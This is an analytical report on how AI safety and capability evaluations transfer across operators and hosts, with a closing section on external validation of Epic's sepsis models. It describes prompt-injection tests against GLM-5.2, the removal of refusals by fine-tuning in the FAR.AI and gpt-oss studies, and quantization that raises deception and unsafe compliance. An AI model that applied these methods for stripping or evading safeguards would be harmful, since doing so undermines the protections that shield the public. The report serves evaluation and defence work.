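In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions less often than the other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones. CAISI tested each model as the public would normally use it, so the American models had their providers' filters and GLM-5.2 had none. The comparison is fair for someone choosing between a hosted model and a downloaded one, but unlike DeepSeek's experiment, it doesn't isolate the quality of the models' own safety training.

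All of these tests left the safeguards inside GLM-5.2 intact. CAISI called the results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because the tests used only prompts and operators can also remove a model's refusals. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, reports that the safeguards of the successor model, GLM-5.3, failed against simple techniques in 64% to 100% of simulated attacks.

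The nonprofit SaferAI also evaluated GLM-5.2. The model refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive cybersecurity or *dual-use* biology (biology with both legitimate and harmful applications), according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which draws on a TechCrunch report. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cybersecurity benchmark.

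On cybersecurity, this matches CAISI's finding for tasks without an openly malicious purpose. On biology, SaferAI got no refusals and CAISI got some, presumably because they used different questions. The trouble with Opus 4.7 shows another limit of hosted evidence. If a model refuses nearly everything, outsiders learn that its safeguards work but cannot measure what it could do without them. CAISI ran its own capability tests on versions of several American models with the providers' external safeguards switched off.

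Some built-in protections are in the operator's own interest. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 as an office assistant in a simulated workspace and hid hostile instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents. None of 31 publicly known attacks of this kind hijacked the model. Attacks that CAISI's automated system developed for each model succeeded more often, though GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models and fewer than the American closed ones. Operators can make an assistant more compliant by removing its refusals, but removing its resistance to hijacking would only expose their own data. Test results for this kind of protection should therefore transfer better than refusal rates, at least to operators who don't accidentally damage the protection by retraining the model.

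Operators can also add their own filters. The French company Mistral, for example, has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that screens text and images against rules written in plain language. A hospital or bank that uses such a filter might bring its risk close to that of a hosted service, but anyone with harmful aims will leave it off.

### What happens when operators retrain the model

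Operators can also change the model itself. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) from the nonprofit FAR.AI tested ten models before and after removing their built-in safeguards. Five models came from Meta's Llama 3 family and five from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. They ranged in size from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, or individual weights.

One test measured how often a model complied with 1,111 requests for help with biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyber attacks. The other was a multiple-choice exam on related technical knowledge, with questions that are generally harmless in themselves.

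The original Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests about biology. After the researchers removed the safeguards, compliance rose to as much as 95%. Removing them hardly changed the models' exam scores, which ranged from around 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest. Meta's safety training had taught the models to withhold dangerous knowledge but had not removed it.

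Dombrowski and colleagues estimated how much dangerous help a model would give by multiplying its compliance rate by its exam score. For a model that scores 85%, the product is 0.04 if it complies 5% of the time and 0.81 if it complies 95% of the time. Most of the original Llama models stayed below 0.05 whatever their size, because the larger ones had more knowledge but also refused more reliably. Without the safeguards, the product rose with size. A developer that tested only the intact models would have no warning that altered copies of its larger models were more dangerous.

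The product is a crude measure. Each exam question has four options, so a model could score 25% by guessing. Even a high score doesn't prove that a model could guide someone through making a weapon. One of the two methods for removing safeguards also damaged the models, lowering the rated quality of their answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. The other method had little effect on quality. The study covers only two families of models, neither of which had safeguards designed to withstand retraining.

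The finding about compliance does not depend on the exam, so none of this weakens it. People also don't need technical skill to benefit from the change, because others can share the altered copies. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models (trained the finished models further on a smaller set of examples) specifically to disable safeguards.

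Refusals can also disappear by accident. Companies often fine-tune a model to suit their own work, and Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that this could compromise the model's safety even when the training examples were harmless. Dombrowski and colleagues, who cite that result, describe how a well-meaning company could adapt a model and then publish it or offer it through an API, and people with worse intentions could find that it refuses less than the original. The toolkit includes sets of 50 and 1,000 harmless training examples so that developers can test for this effect in advance.

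Later work supports these findings. A 2026 review by Casper and colleagues lists harmless fine-tuning among the changes that have produced harmful behaviour in models that were fairly safe when released. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning on a narrow task can make a model misbehave much more broadly. These experiments show that the problem exists, but they do not provide a rate that a developer could apply to thousands of companies with different data and aims. Operators therefore need to repeat the safety tests after fine-tuning, even if nobody meant to change the safeguards.

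### How far OpenAI could push gpt-oss

Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They simulated an attacker by applying OpenAI's own training methods to a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing, and could retrain an existing model extensively but not build a similar one from scratch.

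The first altered version refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its scores on general tests. The researchers then trained the model further in biology and in cybersecurity. In each field, they compared the result with OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below "High" capability in both. In biology, High means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

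In biology, the alterations made a large difference on some tests. On a test covering the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered model beat the human experts' score of roughly 20%. The altered model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. Compared with o3, it scored one point higher on one of OpenAI's own tests and lower on the rest, and about the same on average in tests run with SecureBio, an outside nonprofit.

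The results for cybersecurity were different. The original gpt-oss had never refused the cybersecurity tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Extra training raised its score on professional-level challenges only slightly, within the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, every model failed every task unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues attributed most failures to general weaknesses, such as poor use of time, rather than to a lack of hacking knowledge.

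They also estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. An attacker could make that many attempts unnoticed on a private copy of some software, but would risk detection on a live system. The benefit of a downloaded model's unlimited attempts therefore depends partly on the target.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High capability in either field. Unlike a low rate of misuse on a hosted service, this conclusion doesn't depend on who the users are. But it assumes that no attacker will do much better than OpenAI did. That assumption is easier to defend because OpenAI's testers had some of the best training methods in the industry.

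That assumption could still fail. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training dataset was fairly small, that they used simple tools and that additional training on a large body of text might have achieved more. Attackers can also wait for better tools, since the weights will remain available. OpenAI was also testing a model it wanted to release, although it described its methods and involved SecureBio. The result applies only to gpt-oss. A hosted chatbot that refuses as often might be far more capable once its refusals are removed.

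### Protections that are harder to remove

Safety training comes late in a model's development, after *pretraining*, the long first stage in which the model learns most of what it knows from an enormous collection of text. Casper and colleagues note that knowledge is difficult to remove once a model has it. Some researchers have tried to make safety training resistant to tampering, but Dombrowski and colleagues consider such safeguards relatively brittle, based on Qi and colleagues' 2024 tests of two methods.

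Filtering the pretraining data protects a model at an earlier stage and appears harder to undo. If a developer removes text about dangerous biology before training begins, the model doesn't learn the subject, so an attacker must teach it, which takes more work than stopping the model from refusing. O'Brien and colleagues tried this in 2025 and greatly reduced what their models knew about topics relevant to biological weapons. The filtering needed less than 1% of the computing power used for training, but it also removed many harmless documents.

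Casper and colleagues conclude from this and similar work that filtering out whole fields of science or engineering can give a model more durable safeguards. O'Brien co-wrote their review, so he is partly assessing his own results, but it also covers filtering's failures. Filtering does not have the same lasting effect on simpler tendencies, such as toxic language or a willingness to answer harmful requests, or on very narrow scientific topics. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders use much the same knowledge, and researchers don't yet know whether filtering can remove one side's skills without the other's.

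OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. OpenAI filtered hazardous material, especially about biosecurity, out of the training data and cut several biology datasets by about half. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similar model for which OpenAI had not made the same cuts. Casper and colleagues take this as a sign that the details of the filtering matter. Halving some datasets is milder than removing a subject, so the result doesn't contradict O'Brien's. But it does mean that a developer has to test the finished model before claiming the benefit of filtering.

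Even thorough filtering affects only what a model learns from its training data. An operator can later connect the model to a search engine or give it scientific papers, and filtering does not stop a capable model from using them. In the gpt-oss study, Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the altered model's improvement in biology to the removal of refusals and to web browsing, which suggests that access to outside material could matter. A tampering evaluation of a filtered model should therefore include search tools and relevant documents. Otherwise, evaluators may mistake missing knowledge for an inability to help.

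Casper and colleagues expect that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so tamper resistance can only make removing them harder. That is still useful for transfer, because a developer might show that a model's safeguards withstand any attacker with data and computing power below a certain amount. Such a result would bound the risk from the many operators with few resources, but a determined government could easily exceed the limit.

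### Capability carries over better than refusals

Several evaluators have tested GLM-5.2's skill at cyber attacks, with similar results. CAISI found it similar to Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model that Anthropic released in February 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports the same for a set of 70 short tasks, but finds GLM-5.2 comparable to the older Opus 4.5 on longer simulated attacks. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also places the model in a similar range to Opus 4.6. CAISI and AISI ran their tests without using Z.ai's own service, and CAISI reproduced Z.ai's reported scores on a science test and a mathematics test.

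Agreement of this kind is good evidence that capability depends mostly on the weights, though operators still have some influence. GLM-5.2 scored 5% to 10% lower on mathematics tests without instructions that Z.ai had supplied, and hosts can get different results from identical weights for other technical reasons. A developer's general claims about capability are less reliable than its scores on particular tests. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test.

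The errors also tend to be underestimates. An operator with good tools and time for further training can get more from a model than an evaluator did, and AISI thinks its own set-up slightly underestimated the open models. For misuse, a capability score from a hosted service is therefore closer to a minimum than a maximum. A company that wants to rely on the model's skill faces the opposite risk, because a careless set-up can make the model perform worse than its score.

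A filter's performance, by contrast, transfers only to operators who run an equivalent filter. Refusal rates transfer only to operators who keep the weights unaltered and receive similar requests, and AISI describes refusal training as "often easily reversible" for anyone with the weights. These conditions may well hold inside a hospital or a bank, but they don't hold for the people whose requests most need to be refused.

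In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should test models both with and without safeguards, which companies rarely did at the time, and explain what the results imply for release. If a model shows no dangerous capabilities without safeguards, it is probably safe to host or publish, although testers can never be sure they have found everything it can do. If it shows dangerous capabilities without safeguards but reliably refuses harmful requests with them, a restricted hosted service may be acceptable, but they consider publishing the weights clearly unsafe.

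Wallace and colleagues also use a more permissive standard, which considers how much a release would add to the models that anyone can already download. Part of the case for publishing gpt-oss was that it added little. This is reasonable for a single release, since withholding a model protects nobody if an equally capable one is available. But it makes each developer's decision depend on what others have already published. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could bring open models to a dangerous level.

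## Tests of the same model run by different hosts

When the US evaluator CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on its own servers, it warned that the model might behave differently on other companies' services. Most of those companies don't want to weaken a model, and their customers will assume that results from testing the weights also apply to the service. Researchers can check that assumption by sending the same prompts to several hosts.

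### How identical weights come to behave differently

Running a large model is expensive, so hosts often *quantize* it, which means storing each weight with fewer bits, commonly 8 or 4 instead of 16. The model then needs less memory and usually runs faster, but its weights differ slightly from their trained values. Each host also chooses its own serving software and settings. *IBIB* (2026), a proposal for testing services instead of model names, lists some of the resulting differences, including limits on answer length and the parser that turns the model's text into calls to outside tools. A host may also add a system prompt or a moderation filter, route requests to different versions of the model, and change any of this without telling customers.

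The *chat template* is especially easy to get wrong. A language model receives a conversation as one string of text, and the template adds the markers that show who is speaking. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to run Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. On a standard set of requests, Moonshot's own service made 1,286 valid tool calls, while the copy on vLLM made 218. The software was leaving out the marker for the start of the model's reply, so the model often continued the user's text instead. Fixing this and another formatting fault raised the count to about 1,000 without any change to the weights.

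About a quarter of the calls on vLLM were still invalid, partly because the model sometimes called tools that the request had not offered, such as an image generator mentioned earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which restricts the model to the tools offered, but people who download Kimi K2 don't get it. In software that acts on its own, the Enforcer's absence could affect safety as well as convenience.

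### Testing whether a host serves the published model

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test that needs only the text a host returns. To check an *endpoint*, meaning one host's service for one model, an auditor takes these steps:

1. Run the published weights on a trusted machine, as the reference.
2. Choose 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a passage from Wikipedia, and collect ten continuations of each from the reference and ten from the host, with the same randomness setting.
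3. Compare pairs of continuations of the same prompt and record how often both have the same character in the same position. Average this separately for pairs from the reference, pairs from the host and mixed pairs.
4. Add the reference average to the host average and subtract twice the mixed average.
5. Repeat the calculation many times with both sets of continuations drawn from the reference. If the host's score is higher than 99% of these, conclude that the host is serving something different.

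Suppose pairs of samples from the reference model match at 20% of positions, pairs from the host at 26% and mixed pairs at 19%. The score is 0.20 + 0.26 − 2 × 0.19 = 0.08. If the host were serving the reference model, the three averages would be about equal and the score would be close to zero. In simulations with ten samples per prompt, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as quantization or a hidden watermark. It was much worse at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones.

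Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models, run by nine companies in the summer of 2024. They counted a match with either the full-precision or the 16-bit weights as a pass. Eleven endpoints failed, when fewer than one failure would be expected by chance. Perplexity's endpoints failed for all four models and Amazon's for three. Microsoft Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that would affect the output.

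Text from one of Perplexity's endpoints differed from the Llama reference about as much as text from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model. But the score measures differences in text, which may have little to do with quality. On a coding test, differences in score explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences. A host could fail because of a harmless watermark. It could also pass while refusing fewer dangerous requests than the reference, because the test asks models to continue Wikipedia passages, which gives them little reason to refuse.

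To check safety, an auditor can run the same test with harmful requests. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) did this for unofficial resellers of closed models, using two sets of harmful requests as well as mathematics and science questions. A pass covers only the prompts tested and, according to the paper, should not be treated as proof that a reseller serves the real model.

Later methods are designed to make such audits cheaper or harder to evade. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies models from single-token answers, such as the "random" numbers a model picks most often. Quantization is harder to detect than a change of model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) finds that an audit can detect a 4-bit copy sold as a 16-bit one, but only with suitable prompts, and more easily for some models than others. *IMMACULATE* (2026) checks randomly chosen requests against a full-precision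 run inside protected hardware. This requires the host's cooperation.

### Differences in accuracy and tool use

Developers and customers have mostly wanted to know whether a host makes a model less capable. For its *K2 Vendor Verifier*, Moonshot AI sent 4,000 requests to each host and compared the responses with those from its own service. It checked whether the model called tools for the same requests and whether the calls had a valid format.

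In November 2025, Moonshot published results for 12 outside hosts of one version of Kimi K2. Ten scored at least 80% on a measure of whether the model called tools on the same occasions as it did on Moonshot's own service. Moonshot set the threshold at 80% because its own service averaged only 84% when retested. The other two hosts, Groq and Nebius, scored 70% and 51%. Five hosts made no errors in the format of their tool calls, but only 72% to 73% of calls from four others were valid. Unmodified vLLM and SGLang, two standard programs for running models, scored 76% and 73% on format, so those four hosts were probably running standard software without anything like the Enforcer. Moonshot competes with these hosts for customers, and its comparison marks them down for lacking Moonshot's additions as well as for their own mistakes.

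Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI services, has compared hosts of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b several times. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) describes an early comparison on a mathematics competition. Six of 11 hosts scored 93.3%. Azure scored 80% because it was running an old version of vLLM that ignored the setting for how much the model should reason, and its score rose to 93.3% after Microsoft fixed this. The lowest score, 36.7%, came from CompactifAI, which sells heavily compressed models.

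In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced an index that averages results for tool use, hard academic questions and recall from long documents. The index expresses each host's result as a percentage of the score the official weights get on servers Artificial Analysis runs itself. The latest figures come from its pages *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* and *Kimi K3 (Max) API 服务商基准测试与分析*, the second of which covers a newer Moonshot model.

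| Model | Date | Hosts | Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 11 | Mathematics score | 36.7% | 93.3% |
| Kimi K2 | November 2025 | 12 | Tool calls with a valid format | 72% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120b | November 2026 | 15 | Accuracy relative to reference | 78% | 104% |
| Kimi K3 | November 2026 | 11 | Accuracy relative to reference | 95% | 101% |

Ten of the 15 gpt-oss hosts scored at least 97% of the reference score, so most customers of these hosts get roughly the model that OpenAI released. The larger gaps often have simple causes. Some GLM-5.2 hosts cut answers off before the model finished reasoning, and the strictest of them scored half the reference or less on the academic questions. Some gpt-oss hosts scored 22% on tool use, compared with 37% for the reference, because they handled tool calls differently.

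A host's standing can also change. In August 2025, Together AI was among the best hosts of gpt-oss and Amazon was among the worst. In November 2026, Together AI scored 81% of the reference and Amazon scored 104%. The tests were different, so this comparison may overstate how much the hosts changed, but the Azure repair shows that a result can go out of date within days.

The narrow range for Kimi K3 is encouraging. Moonshot AI says in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, published with the earlier K2.6, that it gives hosts early access to its models so they can check their systems before release. It also works with the developers of vLLM and SGLang to fix faults in that software. This may have helped, but Moonshot's tests of K2 used a different measure, so they can't be used to determine how much hosts improved. Capability results seem to carry over fairly well between hosts when the developer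 supplies a good test and the hosts use it.

### Differences in safety behaviour

The index has no safety test, and accuracy is a poor substitute for one. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) compared 16-bit models with their 4-bit versions. At 4 bits, Qwen2.5-7B lost only 1.7% of its accuracy on a medical exam, but its refusal rate for harmful medical requests fell from 37.3% to 30.7%. The choice of model affected refusal rates more than precision did. At 16 bits, they ranged from 10.2% to 74.9% across the five models tested.

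Safety behaviours can also change independently. In *Jagged Robustness* (2026), one 4-bit quantization method raised a model's rate of deception by 11 percentage points and its compliance with unsafe requests by about 4. Another method, AWQ, raised deception by about 3 points but lowered compliance by about 4. A host therefore can't infer from a steady refusal rate that the model's other safety behaviours are unchanged.

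How much quantization affects a model's safety depends heavily on the method. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reports that an 8-bit format changed the share of safe answers by about one point or less, while GPTQ, another compression method, lowered it by up to 4.6 points. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) cites a study by Kadadekar in which some compressed versions changed refusal rates by as much as 57 points, while a common 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, never changed them by more than 3. Knowing only that a model is quantized is therefore not enough to decide whether a safety result still applies.

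Even a 3-point drop in a model's refusal rate can matter a lot. If a model goes from refusing 98% of hostile requests to refusing 95%, the share it answers rises from 2% to 5%, and harm from those requests could be two and a half times as great. Detecting such a change takes many prompts and repeated runs, because refusals also vary by chance. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that 6.7% to 12% of harmful prompts gave highly unstable results when only the random seed and the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, changed.

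*The name is not the model* reports a rare safety comparison across live services, using a closed model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. In June 2026, the study sent the same 100 harmful requests to Google directly and through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers. Eleven other language models graded the answers and judged 57% of those through OpenRouter harmful, compared with 12% of those from Google directly. When both sets of requests went through OpenRouter, the two rates were almost the same, so the procedure itself did not create the gap.

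Most of the disagreement involved requests about topics such as hacking and fraud. The model explicitly agreed to help with 2 of the 14 most serious requests through OpenRouter and 1 through Google, so a test limited to those requests would not have shown the difference. The compliance rate through OpenRouter also fell from 57% to 19% over twelve days, although the version label stayed the same. The experiment covers one model, and its system prompt pushed the model to be as helpful as possible, so the rates do not describe ordinary use. But the gap in compliance between the two routes is far larger than most of the accuracy differences between hosts.

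### Why outsiders cannot find the cause

*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), examines whether the public can connect a published safety evaluation to the system that answers them. The researchers read the public documents of seven developers and six hosts. Their chain-of-custody criterion requires a provider to identify the exact version it evaluated, show customers which version is serving them, and explain when a change leads to new tests or narrows an earlier safety claim. None of the 13 providers met the full criterion. Some may do part of this privately, but outsiders cannot rely on unpublished records.

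The researchers also ran four small probes of live systems. They looked at answers that steer users away from harm without openly refusing, differences between endpoints for the open-weight model DeepSeek V3, differences between languages within one deployment, and changes over 30 days under settings meant to remove randomness. Behaviour varied in each case. A test that counts only refusals could record the answers that steer users away from harm as failures.

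None of the probes can identify a cause. If one DeepSeek V3 endpoint answers a question that another deflects, the reason could be lower precision, a hidden system prompt, a filter or a different version of the weights. A change over 30 days might come from an update or from routing to different machines. A difference between languages could come from the model's training or from a filter that works better in English. The cause matters because it determines which other hosts are likely to have the same problem.

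To find which component causes a difference between hosts, someone has to change one component and keep the others fixed. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) does this by running five models on five serving programs that the researchers control. However, it measures mathematics, science, factual accuracy and coding, not safety. A customer of a commercial host can't run the same test, because the host controls the components and usually doesn't reveal them.

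### What a host would have to publish

A developer's evaluation can count as evidence about a host's service only if the host identifies the exact weights it runs, their precision, and its serving software, chat template, system prompt, filters, default settings and output limits. The host would also need to say whether requests can go to more than one configuration. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* shows that much of this disclosure is practical. It lists the chips, software version, precision and main launch settings for each reference system, and each result has a date.

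That information would show customers how the service differs from the one the developer tested, but not how much the difference matters. To measure that, the host would also have to run the safety tests on its own endpoint, with its filters on and enough repeats to separate real changes from chance, and publish the results beside the developer's. If the developer's model refuses 98% of a set of requests and the host's service refuses 97%, with a narrow margin of error, the developer's result is a good guide to the service for requests of that kind.

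The host would then have to say which changes trigger a new test, and attach a version identifier to every answer so that customers can tell whether the tested system produced it. *The name is not the model* proposes a signed identifier that covers the system prompt and filters as well as the weights. A host might reasonably keep the details of its filters secret, since attackers could use them, but it could publish a version number that changes whenever the filters do.

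## Medical AI tested at hospitals outside the developer's control

Few hosts of language models publish safety tests of their own services. Hospitals have more experience checking software built by others. In *external validation*, researchers measure a finished model's accuracy on patients from hospitals that played no part in its development. Comparing their result with the developer's directly measures how well the developer's result transfers to an independent operator.

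### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, so Epic Systems offers a model that estimates each patient's risk. Epic supplies medical-records software to more than half of US hospitals. *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Jercich) reports that Epic built the first version of the model on 405,000 patient encounters. Each hospital runs the model on its own patients. The model scores every patient from 0 to 100 several times an hour, and the hospital chooses the score at which staff receive an alert.

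Epic reported an *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a random patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a random patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan reported a much lower AUC for the model, 0.63. They examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine, the university's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted a patient as having sepsis if the patient met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, or had a diagnosis code for sepsis plus two signs of inflammation and one of organ failure within six hours. By this definition, 7% of stays involved sepsis.

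Michigan Medicine set the alert at a score of 6, within the range Epic recommended. At that setting, the model missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital stays. Only 12% of alerts were correct, so staff would need to evaluate about eight patients to find one with sepsis. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, and these are the people it might have helped. They accounted for 7% of sepsis cases and fewer than 3% of alerts.

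In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, traced the gap to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician acted, such as by ordering antibiotics. A model trained this way learns to predict the sepsis that doctors notice, when they notice it. An earlier test pointed to the same problem. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) found an AUC of 0.73 at five Colorado hospitals, also using diagnosis codes. But patients reached the alert score a median of seven hours after staff drew blood for their first lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis.

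In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much a sepsis model's accuracy depends on the timing of the scores counted. They calculated the model's accuracy three times on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, changing only which scores they counted.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were correct |
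|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Only the scores in the last row could have given a doctor new information, and on those the model did no better than chance. Part of the fall occurred because sepsis is hard to predict early, since a simple comparison model that ignored doctors' orders also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Epic's model fell further, probably because its inputs include treatments such as antibiotics.

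Changing which scores were used shifted the AUC by 0.40 at a single hospital, twice the largest gap between Epic's range and the 2021 result. The 2021 study therefore doesn't prove that moving the model to Michigan made it less accurate. Much of the apparent drop may already have been present at Epic's own test sites but hidden by the way Epic measured success.

### Epic's reply

Epic said that the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. In a statement quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, the company said that a threshold of 6 suits a rapid response team that wants to "cast a wide net", while doctors and nurses on the wards would want a higher one. Epic also told the Pew Charitable Trusts, for *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*,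 that the researchers had defined sepsis differently and overlooked two earlier studies.

The objection about the threshold is fair with regard to the number of alerts, but a higher threshold would have missed more than 67% of cases. Changing the threshold also would not affect the AUC, which summarises performance across all thresholds. The objection about definitions is stronger. Singh himself said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, although he considered its definition of little use to hospitals or patients.

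Epic had better evidence on outcomes. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* mentions a sample of 11,500 patients in which use of Epic's system was associated with a 4% reduction in deaths from sepsis. Fewer deaths would matter more than any AUC, but the association could also come from other improvements hospitals make when they introduce a sepsis alert.

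### More hospitals, then a new model

A later study covered more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals in one network between 2020 and 2022, and found AUCs from 0.54 to 0.72. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses. A higher rate of sepsis does not lower the AUC by itself, so the likelier explanation is that sepsis is harder to recognise in people who are already very ill. A single AUC doesn't give a hospital the separate figures it would need to reweight the result for its own patients.

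*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Houston. The model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases within the six-hour window that Epic recommended. Half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after the sepsis had begun.

By then Epic had released a second version. It began developing this version in February 2021, before the Michigan study appeared, and gave it to customers in August 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). The new version uses an international consensus definition called Sepsis-3, which is based on signs of organ failure around the time of a suspected infection. Hospitals can also train it on data from their own past patients.

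In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested Epic's updated sepsis model on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the developer's figure was a good guide. The first version, running in the background on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84. Even when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the new version scored between 0.80 and 0.90.

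All four systems had first trained the new version on local data, so the study tests whether the method transfers when combined with local training. Wong and colleagues could not say how the model would perform without that training. Even with it, the alert threshold did not transfer. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of cases and Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many patients or receive far too many alerts. Between 74% and 87% of the patients flagged at these thresholds did not have sepsis. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if a blood count is missing, which removed 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases from the test.

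Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system, trained the second version on its own data and then ran it silently for almost six months, hiding the scores from staff so that alerts could not influence the treatment researchers would later use to judge them. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) report AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94 for the same scores under three accepted definitions of sepsis. For Sepsis-3, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order. A silent trial like this probably gives a hospital the best evidence it can get before relying on a model.

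In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 health organisations were using the improved second version and that more than 100 were still using the first.

### How much accuracy models usually lose

Sepsis is an unusually difficult case. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) pooled outside tests of several Epic models and compared the results with the company's own figures.

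| What the model predicts | Epic's AUC | Pooled AUC from outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Death, for end-of-life planning | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |

The deterioration model transferred almost perfectly on average, but its results at individual sites ranged from 0.63 to 0.85. The end-of-life model showed a large loss, partly because two of its three studies covered only cancer patients, who resemble one another more than a general population does and are therefore harder to rank. The third study covered older adults in general and found 0.82. Epic replied in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* that most of the studies concerned its first-generation models and that it already advises customers to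 validate and customise its models locally.

In *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues (2025) found 572 studies of models that predict deterioration in intensive care. Only 84 had tested a model at a hospital outside its development data. In those tests, the AUC fell by 0.037 on average. About half of the models lost more than 0.05, while roughly one in twenty gained that much. The largest loss was 0.391, enough to make an excellent model useless.

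A developer can't predict a model's performance at a new hospital by subtracting the average loss of 0.037 from its own result, because the variation between models is much larger than that. The average loss may also be larger in practice. Two public American datasets featured in 83% of the validated studies, so many of the "new hospitals" were already familiar to researchers in the field. The tests also used stored records, so they didn't depend on nurses taking photographs or responding to alerts.

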